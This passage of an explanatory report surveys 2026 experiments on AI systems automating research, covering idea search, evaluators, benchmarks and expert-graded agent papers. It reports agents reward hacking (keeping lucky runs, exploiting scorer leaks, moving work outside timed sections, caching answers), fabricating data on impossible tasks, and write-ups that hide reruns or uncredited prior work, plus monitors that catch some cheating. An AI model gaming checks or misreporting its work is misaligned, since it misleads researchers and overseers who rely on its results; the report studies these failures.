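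Feedback clearly helped on pre-training, where GPT-5 did better with the search than when it produced the same number of ideas without seeing any results. But much of the post-training gain, from 48.0% to 69.4%, needed no feedback. In a separate trial, Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed 50 ideas, and the best scored 60.4%, more than half of the way to 69.4%.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 also stopped finding better ideas early. Sonnet found the 69.4% recipe in round 2. It had discovered that a simpler training method worked better than the standard one, and it spent the remaining rounds on variations of that method, none of which improved on the recipe. Only Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas in later rounds, and it found its best pre-training recipe in round 9. One model out of three is weak evidence that longer searches help, but Opus 4.5 was also among the strongest models available at the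 time, and stronger ones have come out since.

### Why the best idea matters more than the average

In this experiment, ideas that changed the algorithm made post-training results worse on average. They averaged between 44.5% and 46.5% for each of the three models, while the unchanged code scored 48.0%. One of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas lowered accuracy to 19.2%. These failures didn't hurt the final result, because the search could discard them and keep the best idea.

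A research loop can therefore do well even if its average idea is terrible, provided that failed tests take little time and compute and successes can be identified. The more ideas it tests, the more likely the top score is partly luck. The average quality of ideas matters more when each test takes a lot of time or compute, or when progress comes from many small gains adding up, as it did in Karpathy's run.

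Si and colleagues also tried to train a model to generate better ideas. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Over 40 rounds, the average score on the post-training task rose from 25.3% to 34.3%. These averages are low because an idea scored zero if its code failed to run. The best score in each round rose and fell with no clear trend, so the model had not become more likely to produce an outstanding idea.

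Suppose a simple change runs 90% of the time and then scores 50%, while an ambitious one runs 30% of the time and scores 65%. If crashes count as zero, the simple change averages 45% and the ambitious one 19.5%. Training that maximises the average will favour the simple change, even though the ambitious one, with its higher score, is the discovery. The model in the experiment seems to have shifted towards simple changes in this way. Ideas that came with longer reasoning crashed more often, and the model's reasoning became much shorter during training.

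Its ideas also became more alike. At the start of the pre-training experiment, 51 of the 128 ideas in a round were versions of the same two. One was to replace a standard method of rescaling the numbers inside the model with a different standard method, and the other was to average the model's weights over time. By round 68, versions of these two ideas made up 119 of the 128.

Suppose that one in every 100 of the less common ideas is excellent. A round with 77 of them, as at the start, has about a 54% chance of including at least one excellent idea (1 − 0.99⁷⁷). A round with nine has about a 9% chance. The laboratory pays for 128 experiments in either case. More samples help only if they differ, because the 119th test of a familiar idea adds no new information.

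Asking a model for more ideas, without training it further, runs into the same limit. Zhong and colleagues made their groups of proposals up to 17 times larger, and the overlap with human research levelled off far below the human level. They measured variety as the share of a proposal's content that no similar proposal in its group repeats. In machine learning systems, one of their four areas, human papers scored 85% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, left to choose its own topics, scored 17%. Variety is necessary, but varied proposals can still be mostly wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 81% when its agents had assigned topics and could read one another's proposals, yet those proposals matched only 2.3% of the content of the human papers, whereas human papers matched 13.6% of each other's content. The expert reviewers gave their lowest ratings to the proposals that no human paper resembled, so the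 unusual ideas were probably not better than what people had thought of.

### What might stop the narrowing

One explanation is the training objective. The more often a model proposes an idea, the more of the training signal that idea gets, so it becomes more common still, even when other ideas score just as well. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) describes this as a rich-get-richer loop. The same narrowing appears in *REI* (2026), which trains a model to propose improvements to recommender systems. Changes to the formula that the recommender system optimises tend to bring quick gains, and they can crowd out slower work that could be worth more in the long run, such as modelling a user's different interests.

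If the objective is the problem, changing it should help. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reviews methods that give a bonus for rare answers, or that train a model to produce answers in proportion to their reward rather than maximise its average reward. These methods come from work on reasoning problems, where checking an answer takes very little compute. In the pre-training experiment, a single round of 128 ideas used 1,024 GPUs. Si and colleagues tried penalising ideas that resembled earlier ones. The ideas stayed varied, but the scores were not markedly better, and the researchers stopped the run early.

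The other explanation is that the system writing the code was too weak. If it can't implement ambitious ideas, they score zero however good they are, and the model learns to avoid them. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) uses this disagreement to test models' judgement by asking them which problem researchers should work on next. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the training objective, but the answer counted as correct was improving the system that writes the code.

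The original experiment offers some support for that answer. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the code for its own post-training ideas, 84% of them ran, compared with 42% when GPT-5 wrote the code. The choice of programmer alone can therefore halve the number of ideas that get a fair trial. Repeating the reinforcement learning with a much stronger programmer and the same objective would help separate the two explanations. If the model still settled on two simple ideas, the objective would be the main problem. Coding agents have improved a great deal since January 2026, so this experiment should now be feasible.

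## Telling real results from false ones

A research loop that tries every idea relies on its evaluator to pick out the ones that worked. The more ideas the loop generates, the more bad ones the evaluator has to catch, and even a fairly accurate test lets through a surprising number of them.

### How false results get through

Suppose a system generates 10,000 ideas, of which 1% work, and its test passes 80% of the ideas that work and 5% of those that don't.

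| Stage | Real ideas left | False ideas left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After one test | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| After an independent repeat | 64 | 25 | 72% |

The first test passes 575 ideas, but about six in seven of them are worthless. Repeating the test takes little work by comparison, because only those 575 need it, but it wrongly rejects another 16 real ideas. A proof checker would remove nearly all the false passes if the ideas were provable claims.

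Better ideas also help. If 10% of them worked, 64% of those that passed the first test would be real.

The repeat helps so much only because the errors in this example are independent. Suppose that 99 of the 495 false ideas passed because of a flaw in the test rather than by chance. Those 99 will pass every time, so 35% of the ideas that pass one repeat are real, and more repeats don't raise that share.

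A stricter test passes fewer false ideas but usually rejects more real ones. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no general procedure can avoid both errors for every possible program, because a program's behaviour can depend on the verdict. For example, a program could contain a copy of the checking procedure and perform badly if the procedure would accept it and well if it would not, so either verdict would be wrong. With a finite list of candidates and a limit on each test, a computer can check them all, but the guarantee covers only the score on those tests. Real loops have such limits, so the quality of the tests matters more than the theorem.

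Better models don't automatically remove the bottleneck in checking results. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that a better model lets one person produce many more plausible results with little extra effort, but someone still has to check each one separately. This applies most to claims that an expert has to check, since a computer can run thousands of short tests at once.

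*The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) presents an economic model of peer review in which reviewers volunteer more time when they expect their reviews to contribute more to science. Past a certain point, making papers easier to produce never increases verified knowledge and can reduce it, even if editors make the best possible decisions. This finding comes from a model, not from measurements of journals, but an AI laboratory whose staff had to read every promising result could face a similar problem.

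*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) compares 22 domains and concludes that self-improvement can be applied in those where people can check the results. The models' ability determines only whether it would be worth the effort.

### What each kind of evaluator can miss

In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank evaluators in four levels. Those in the lower levels are less reliable but can judge a wider range of work.

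| Evaluator | What a pass means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step of the proof follows | A wrongly stated theorem, a bug in the checker, a result that is already known |
| Executed test | The program did well on the cases tried | Other cases, loopholes in the test, luck |
| Learned judge | A model trained or prompted to judge rated the work highly | Persuasive errors, sameness across many ideas |
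| The model's own confidence | The model is sure | Mistakes it is sure about |

Lean is a programming language in which a small, trusted program checks every step of a proof. It checks the theorem as someone wrote it in Lean, which may not be the theorem they meant. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test that asks language models to settle conjectures about number sequences, probably contains some conjectures that were written incorrectly in Lean, and these are likely to be easier to settle than the correct ones. A system that works through a long list would then settle a disproportionate share of the faulty ones. The danger may be small, because people reviewed all 44 conjectures that an earlier system had settled and found no such errors.

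The checking software can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a false proof that Lean accepted when it was set to trust its compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions. Lean's developers fixed a memory error within hours and the remaining fault within five days. A standard command that lists a proof's assumptions would have shown that this one relied on the compiler.

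A valid proof can also repeat a known result. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that AI screening and expert review yielded answers to 13 of 700 supposedly open problems, but eight of those answers were already in the literature.

A proof can cover every case, including those that nobody wrote a test for. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an AI that converted zlib, a compression library, into Lean. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every input.

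That is possible because "correct" has an exact meaning for compression. Nobody can give a similar proof that a new training method will produce a better language model, so AI research mostly depends on experiments.

Learned judges agree with people about 80% of the time on one well-known test, according to Chen and colleagues, but they tend to favour longer answers and their own. They also become less reliable as a system learns to score well with them. The true quality of the system's work rises at first and then declines. In the example with 10,000 ideas, a judge that was right about 80% of the real ideas and 80% of the false ones would pass 80 real ideas and 1,980 false ones, so fewer than 4% of the ideas it passed would be real.

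Models that judge research also tend to be too generous. SoundnessBench, one of the tests in the survey, asked twelve leading models to assess 1,099 research proposals whose soundness human reviewers had already scored. The models were too optimistic to serve as the only first filter. A model that scores one idea at a time also can't detect whether the ideas resemble each other. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gives the example of a thousand ideas that each count as new compared with the literature but follow a handful of templates.

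A model's own confidence is easy to obtain, but training on it rewards the mistakes the model is most sure about. In an experiment called the Mirror Loop, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without any outside information. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the later rounds mostly reworded existing text. With a single outside check in the third round, the revisions began to add more new information again.

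### The best of twenty runs

The best of many runs of a useless method looks good by luck, just as the best of many worthless candidates does. Suppose someone runs such a method 20 times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best run will on average score about 1.9 standard deviations above the method's true accuracy. If the true accuracy is 70% and the standard deviation is one point, someone who reports only the best run would report about 71.9%, while 20 fresh runs would again average about 70%.

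The remedy is to choose a method with one set of runs and measure it with new ones. Prime Intellect built a version of this into its speed contest, in which agents try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. To claim a record, an agent has to run its recipe eight times on seeds it can't change. The average must beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts. In earlier trials, agents abused the number of runs to pass the statistical test.

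A one-in-a-thousand rule still passes about one of every thousand useless recipes that agents submit, so a loop that produces far more claims needs a stricter rule.

### Agents that optimise the score

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a strong model from a weaker model's labels. Researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The measure was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

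(student's score − teacher's score) / (ideal student's score − teacher's score)

The student is the strong model trained on the teacher's labels, and the ideal student is the same model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ideal student 80% and the actual student 75%, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

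The agents could submit unlimited attempts and see each score, so they may have fitted their methods partly to the test. Results on new tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, with the coding result about double the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. These results show that the agents had found real improvements, though the size of the gain depended heavily on the task.

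The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. The gain was half a point, which could be noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The researchers made only one attempt, and they suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude. So the trial provides no evidence that the discoveries help at full scale, and only weak evidence that they don't.

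Some agents also reward hacked. They used patterns in the data that gave away the answers, kept the luckiest of many runs, or extracted information about the answers from the scoring system. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions stopped the reward hacking only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. On mathematics and coding, some of the shortcuts even worked on test data the researchers had chosen to differ from the training data. The researchers disqualified the gamed entries they detected.

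Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, is shifting from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. Their experiment supports this for problems where a single number measures success. Anthropic says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and most alignment problems don't yet have such a measure.

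Claude Fable 5 produced a similar mixture of real and false gains on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. The contest is to train a neural network to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one GPU, and the record was 1.98 seconds. The automatic timing showed a 22% improvement, but some of Fable's changes exploited the rules, for example by moving work outside the timed part of the run. People then audited the code, removed those changes and ran the best solution 200 times. They measured an improvement of 7.6%, for a time of 1.828 seconds.

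Fable had still beaten the record by training on shrunken pictures first, a technique already used in other image contests but new to this one. If a loop had relied only on the timer, it would have kept the false gains along with the real one. Rejecting every submission that contained a trick would have discarded the record.

In many cases, Fable finished the work it considered legitimate and turned to the more dubious speedups only after an automatic message to keep improving.

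### When the right answer is to stop

Pressure to continue matters even more when a task is impossible. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models 33 research tasks that nobody could complete honestly. The only correct response was to report that the task couldn't be done. One task, for example, provided a data file with column headings but no data.

The models produced unreliable work in 34.2% of the 231 runs. Human graders classed 15.6% of all runs as outright misconduct, such as inventing results and concealing it. The other unreliable runs had less serious flaws, which could include openly using invented data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed misconduct in one task, GPT-5.2 in two, and Kimi 2.5 Pro in 12.

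These figures don't measure how often AI research is fraudulent, since every task was a trap. The standard instructions also forbade the agent to stop, ask for help or report failure, which ruled out the only correct response. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the three missing-data tasks without those instructions. The models made up data almost as often, in 55.6% of runs compared with 57.1% before, but they were much more likely to admit it. Undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% of runs to 3.2%.

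A disclaimer that a result was invented helps a human reader, but an automated research loop that reads only the final number will still store the result. Some reports mentioned their limitations in one section but left the unsupported conclusions unchanged in the others. Misleading write-ups also appeared in InnovationEval, a test of original AI research whose tasks were not designed as traps.

Yang and colleagues also tried to automate the grading. They gave an AI grader a checklist for each task and either the final report or the full record of the agent's actions, but the grader's accuracy stayed below 85%. The human grades have weaknesses too, because the researchers did the grading themselves and did not measure how often they agreed.

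### Automating the checks

One reply is that AI can do the checking too, through hidden tests, replication and formal proof. The best evidence for hidden tests comes from a follow-up to the weak-to-strong experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery.

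The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know that one extra benchmark existed. Each agent had to write down its method before seeing any results, so it couldn't change the explanation afterwards. A second AI model read the code and blocked forbidden shortcuts. The main score was a geometric mean of several benchmarks, so a method scored zero if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve.

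For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved results on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over. These results are good evidence that varied and hidden tests can make an automated loop much more trustworthy.

An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same model, hoping for a lucky score. None of the 39 became a reported result. The true number may be higher, since the monitor relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning. Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. They also warn that the best of about 150 scores is biased upwards, for the same reason as the best of 20 runs.

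The automated check on general ability was weaker. It rejected a method only if the model's score fell by more than noise could explain, and with a few hundred questions, a drop of about 11 points could pass. On a test of following instructions, scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely and the ten cases independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The methods therefore probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions, although Anthropic reports that they did not degrade capabilities.

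AI can also write the tests. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that generates programs to check agents' work on tasks. On one benchmark, its verdicts agreed with the official ones at a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It mostly erred by rejecting correct solutions, which is usually better than accepting wrong ones when a research loop has plenty of ideas. If the test in the first example passed only 60% of the real ideas but only 1% of the others, 38% of the ideas that passed would be real, up from 14%.

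Replication is easy to automate when runs are short. In 62 of about 100 runs in Prime Intellect's contest, the agent measured the noise itself, although the rules supplied an estimate. Some agents then compared two recipes on the same seed, which let them detect smaller differences with the same amount of compute. But a laboratory can't train its largest model eight times to check one improvement, so it has to rely on tests with smaller models.

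Formal proof now needs much less human labour. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to put OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and verify it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes another system that translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and proves it, with a separate program checking each step. A person still has good reason to read the translated statement, because the checker doesn't test whether it matches the original question.

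Hidden tests have a similar limit, because somebody has to know what to test for. A new kind of bad behaviour has no benchmark, and a harmful side effect goes unnoticed if nobody measures it. Chen and colleagues add in their survey that a loop with an excellent evaluator can still work on a question that is no longer worth answering. For example, agents could keep making real gains on the CIFAR-10 record, hundredths of a second at a time, long after anyone had a use for a faster time.

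## Testing whether AI can complete original research by itself

In most experiments with research loops, people choose the problem and define the score, and the agent only has to raise that score. A whole research project also requires judgement about what to try and when to stop.

A fair test of whether AI can do all this needs a question whose answer the model has never seen and a human result to compare its answer with. It's hard to have both, because the best human results are in published papers, which soon become training data for new models.

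Some developers have an agent write a paper and send it to a conference for blind review, where the reviewers don't know who wrote it. Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues consider this kind of evidence weak (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results suggest that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

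### A hidden method

InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, uses a human result that is too recent to be in the tested models' training data. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were asked to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. Each model had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one GPU running for 3,000 hours or many running for less time.

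The human result was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The measure was the share of SDPO's gain over the baseline that an agent's method achieved. For example, if the baseline scored 50, SDPO 60 and the agent's method 52, its share would be 20%.

On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35%. But its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, Sol's share fell to 15%. Even this small improvement seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

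Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also gave detailed explanations of mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. A laboratory using these agents would have to check everything they reported.

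Newer models came out before Epoch finished its write-up. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so they probably did not have to think of the idea themselves, but they still did not match the published score. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its account of the work did not mention SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments gave negative results. Epoch also gave the older Fable 5 the text of the paper, and that model also fell short of the published score, so carrying out the idea was an obstacle even when a model did not have to think of it.

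There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. First, SDPO is a human success, and many human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would presumably also fail to find anything as good. Second, Fable 5's result may understate what the model can do because, according to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. It is unclear whether those limits affected this task.

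### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on papers that were not yet public, so no model could have learned the answers. In their method, called shadow evaluation, an agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper and writes its own paper on that question. The original authors then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about how the personas a language model can adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect that the data given to a prediction model has changed from the kind it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own model use, separate GPU credits, and full internet access. The original authors helped set budgets they thought would be enough to address the question.

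The authors rejected both papers. The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 and the data paper 1, the lowest possible score. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the data paper, objected that the agent had tested a few signals from inside the prediction model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal exists. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found the choice of experiments bizarre and thought the agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied. Nguyen and Africa both found the writing very hard to follow.

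The agents' first ideas were much better than their papers. The literature reviews impressed both reviewers, who also said the initial hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agents also managed the engineering, including repairing faulty GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments. In a survey beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about engineering had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

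The agents stopped exploring too soon when their first experiments failed. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The data agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly on the basis of small tests with artificial data. It had 110 hours left but never resumed the search. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that such a detector could not exist. The task may have encouraged this, because it required a paper and gave the agent no option to report failure.

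Each agent could ask a separate AI reviewer for criticism. This reviewer never accepted a draft over about 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed better experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which tests agents that write whole papers, also warns against relying on this tool alone.

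The AI reviewer's criticisms suggest that models are better at recognising bad research than fixing it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, in case the first scaffold had caused the failure. Sol found a real dataset in which the data had changed, which was better than the mostly artificial data used in the first attempt. But it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, much of it on trying out hypotheses, and had little money left to test its chosen solution properly. Like the first attempt, it made no new contribution.

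The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the researchers are also known for arguing that runaway self-improvement is not imminent. These biases could have lowered the scores, but probably not enough to turn good papers into clear rejections. Both papers broke the conference's page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

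Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, whereas Epoch did. One possible reason is that a lucky run can raise a numerical score but does little to persuade an expert who reads the whole paper.

### A contest with a running score

Prime Intellect's speed contest suits agents better. Agents start with a recipe that needs 3,290 training steps to bring a small language model to a set standard, and the best claimed human result is 2,600 steps. They know a better recipe exists but can't look it up. The table gives the best result for six of the 18 models.

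| Model | Steps needed | Share of the human gain achieved | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5's share is 564 of the 690 steps between the starting recipe and the human result. The runs differ greatly in length, so the table exaggerates some gaps between models. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had reached 3,010 steps and Opus 5 3,045. Two runs of the same model typically differ by about 54 steps at that point, so the one-day results don't show which model is better. Prime Intellect also started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising, so these figures are better than a typical run would produce.

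The percentage also depends on the contest. Prime Intellect cites a similar test by the company Intology, in which agents working for about 2.7 days recovered less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months.

Even so, Fable 5 achieved over 80% of the human gain in this contest but failed to improve performance in InnovationEval. A larger computing budget can't explain the difference, because eight GPUs running for 8.7 days supply about 1,670 GPU-hours, well under the 3,000 that Epoch provided. More likely, many small changes, each close to a known technique, can add up to a record in the speed contest. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

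Almost all the models found the same winning ideas but tested them differently. The weaker ones often rejected a whole family of ideas after one run, or mistook their own bugs for evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of errors in its own code. The stronger models tested borderline ideas three times and retried failed ideas when the recipe changed, since a change that does nothing in one recipe may help in another. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 began to test pairs of changes that each made the result worse alone but worked well together.

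Repeating runs makes an agent less likely to discard real improvements. Suppose an idea improves the score by exactly one standard deviation of the noise between runs, and the noise is normally distributed. If the agent runs the old and new recipes once each, the new one will look worse about 24% of the time. With three runs of each, this falls to 11%, and with eight, to 2%. An agent that drops every idea that looks worse after a single run of each recipe will lose about a quarter of its real improvements of this size.

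### How often the results are new

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for new methods in a wider range of work. They gave seven models three attempts at each of 36 tasks from *AutoLab* (2026), a benchmark of long optimisation problems such as training a model or speeding up code for a GPU. Each task starts with a working but deliberately poor program. The model has two to 12 hours to improve it, and an automatic test compares the result with an expert's solution.

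Of the 252 best solutions, one for each model and task, 111 mainly combined several established techniques. Only three counted as new approaches, while 16 exploited shortcuts in the test. Kimi K2.7 Code produced one of the three new approaches on a task that involved predicting the next frame in a sequence. Its solution estimated how things were moving and then corrected the remaining errors. The components were familiar, but the standard approaches to the task don't combine them this way.

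A language model made the first classification, and people reviewed only the solutions it had marked as new, so they may have missed new solutions that the model had not marked. The low number is also hard to interpret without a human comparison, because most experts who had a few hours to speed up a program would probably use known techniques too.

The models differed more in consistency than in their best work. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the strongest and weakest was 0.237 for the average of three attempts but 0.122 for the best of three. All seven were good at turning a proposed change into working code. They varied more in how quickly they found a good direction and how well they kept their gains and recovered from setbacks.

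Li and colleagues also tested whether agents learn from experience. Halfway through a task, they erased an agent's notes and memory but kept its current program. For six of the seven models, agents with erased memories produced a worse next version of the program, on average, than agents with intact memories.

Experience from other tasks was less reliable. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote down lessons about checking its work and undoing bad changes, and its average score on new tasks rose by 0.093. Gemini 3.1 Pro took a trick it had learned on one task and used it on another, where the goal was to compute a kind of digital fingerprint faster. It stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test. The score rose by 0.620, but the computation was no faster. Reward hacking can therefore spread from one project to another when an agent reuses what it has learned.

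A new method may also fail outside the problem where the agent found it. *MLS-Bench* tests for this with 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. The agent has to improve one component of a system and show that the improvement holds in other settings and at other scales. This requirement makes the benchmark more like AI development than a contest with one small model is.

### What separates success from failure

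The agents seem to do well when they can combine known techniques in small steps and get a quick, reliable result from each. They do badly when they must decide what counts as good evidence, or when a promising idea needs several attempts before it works. Task length doesn't explain these results, because Fable 5 kept improving its recipe for more than eight days, whereas the personas agent settled too early, on its first day. A numerical score helps, but the agents failed on InnovationEval even though it had one.

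In all three experiments, AI models mistakenly treated a failed test as proof that the idea didn't work. The weaker models in the speed contest dropped ideas after one bad run, and the data agent ruled out six approaches based on small tests. Fable 5.1's attempt at SDPO is the clearest case because SDPO is known to work.

METR's latest results also show a difference between work with a clear score and work that needs judgement. METR rates tasks by how long people take to do them, and had earlier found that the length of the tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The November update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

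In one of these, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The failure to design useful evaluations matters more for automated research, especially if Wen and colleagues are right that evaluation design is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research. However, how far models fall short of people at this task depends on how many human designs would pass the same review.

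Research also takes judgement about which question to study. Hall and Myers (2026) report in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that on *SnyderBench*, a test in political economy, the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Political economy is very different from AI research, but the result shows that a model that designs studies well won't necessarily choose good questions.

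### How much weight the results can bear

InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations cover only three research questions in total. An agent that could answer half of all such questions would fail three in a row one time in eight, and an agent that could answer 30% would do so about a third of the time. The results are therefore good evidence against a reliable automated researcher, but weak evidence against one that succeeds occasionally. The logs provide further evidence because they show different models making similar mistakes.

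Occasional success could be enough for a company that ran many projects at once. If 5% of 1,000 projects succeeded, the company would have 50 new results. But experts would have to do a great deal of checking to find them among the 950 failures, some of which would have misleading write-ups. In the speed contest, by comparison, a program can verify each record.

The budgets were small compared with a large laboratory's. OpenRSI, a project that is building larger tests, plans tasks that use about 5,800 to 20,900 GPU-hours per run. More computing power might have allowed better experiments in InnovationEval. It is less likely to have improved the results of the shadow evaluations with Opus 4.8, where both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues expect that more time would have produced longer papers with the same faults. Fable 5's long run in the speed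 contest suggests they may be wrong about agents that can use extra time well.

A better scaffold could also help. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 revise the scaffold of a weaker model, LongCat 2.0, over four rounds. The new version had the agent save its best result and, after every five saved versions, check whether progress had stalled. On one task, this check led the agent to rewrite its program in a faster language, and the score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The revised scaffold helped on similar tasks but brought no clear gain on unrelated ones. When Kirgis and colleagues asked Fable 5 to improve their own scaffold, it made sweeping changes based on single examples and did not fix the main problems.

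AI development may also depend less on open-ended research than these tests imply. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect agents to speed up measurable work, such as making models more efficient, but don't expect this to cause explosive progress. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how far AI can advance through measurable tasks alone. METR has studied the separate question of how much agents speed up existing researchers at Anthropic.

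The strongest objection is that newer models have replaced most of those tested. Kirgis and colleagues supported their findings with a board game at which older models did not improve even after 30 attempts with notes. But Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 improve substantially over ten games. Epoch has also tested AI on its own staff's work, including planning research projects. AI failed every task in an earlier attempt to automate one researcher's job, but in October 2026 Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% on a larger collection of tasks, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

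Given these gains, we can't assume that the newest models would fail the same research questions. But the gains don't show that the models would succeed, because learning a game and doing an organisation's regular work are both easier to specify than original research. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more shadow evaluations with Opus 5 and Fable 5. If those agents go back to exploring after their first ideas fail, and the original authors accept some of their papers, the main weakness found in 2026 will have begun to disappear.

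## Counting verified breakthroughs

In the shadow evaluations, an expert had to judge each paper, and the experts rejected them all. In mathematics, a computer can often check the results, and AI systems solved some of the field's most famous open problems in 2026.

A verified breakthrough is a new and important result that something other than its producer has checked. A proof checker can confirm that a result is correct, but people still have to decide whether it is new and how important it is. Most of the difficulty in counting breakthroughs comes from those decisions.

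### Three famous problems

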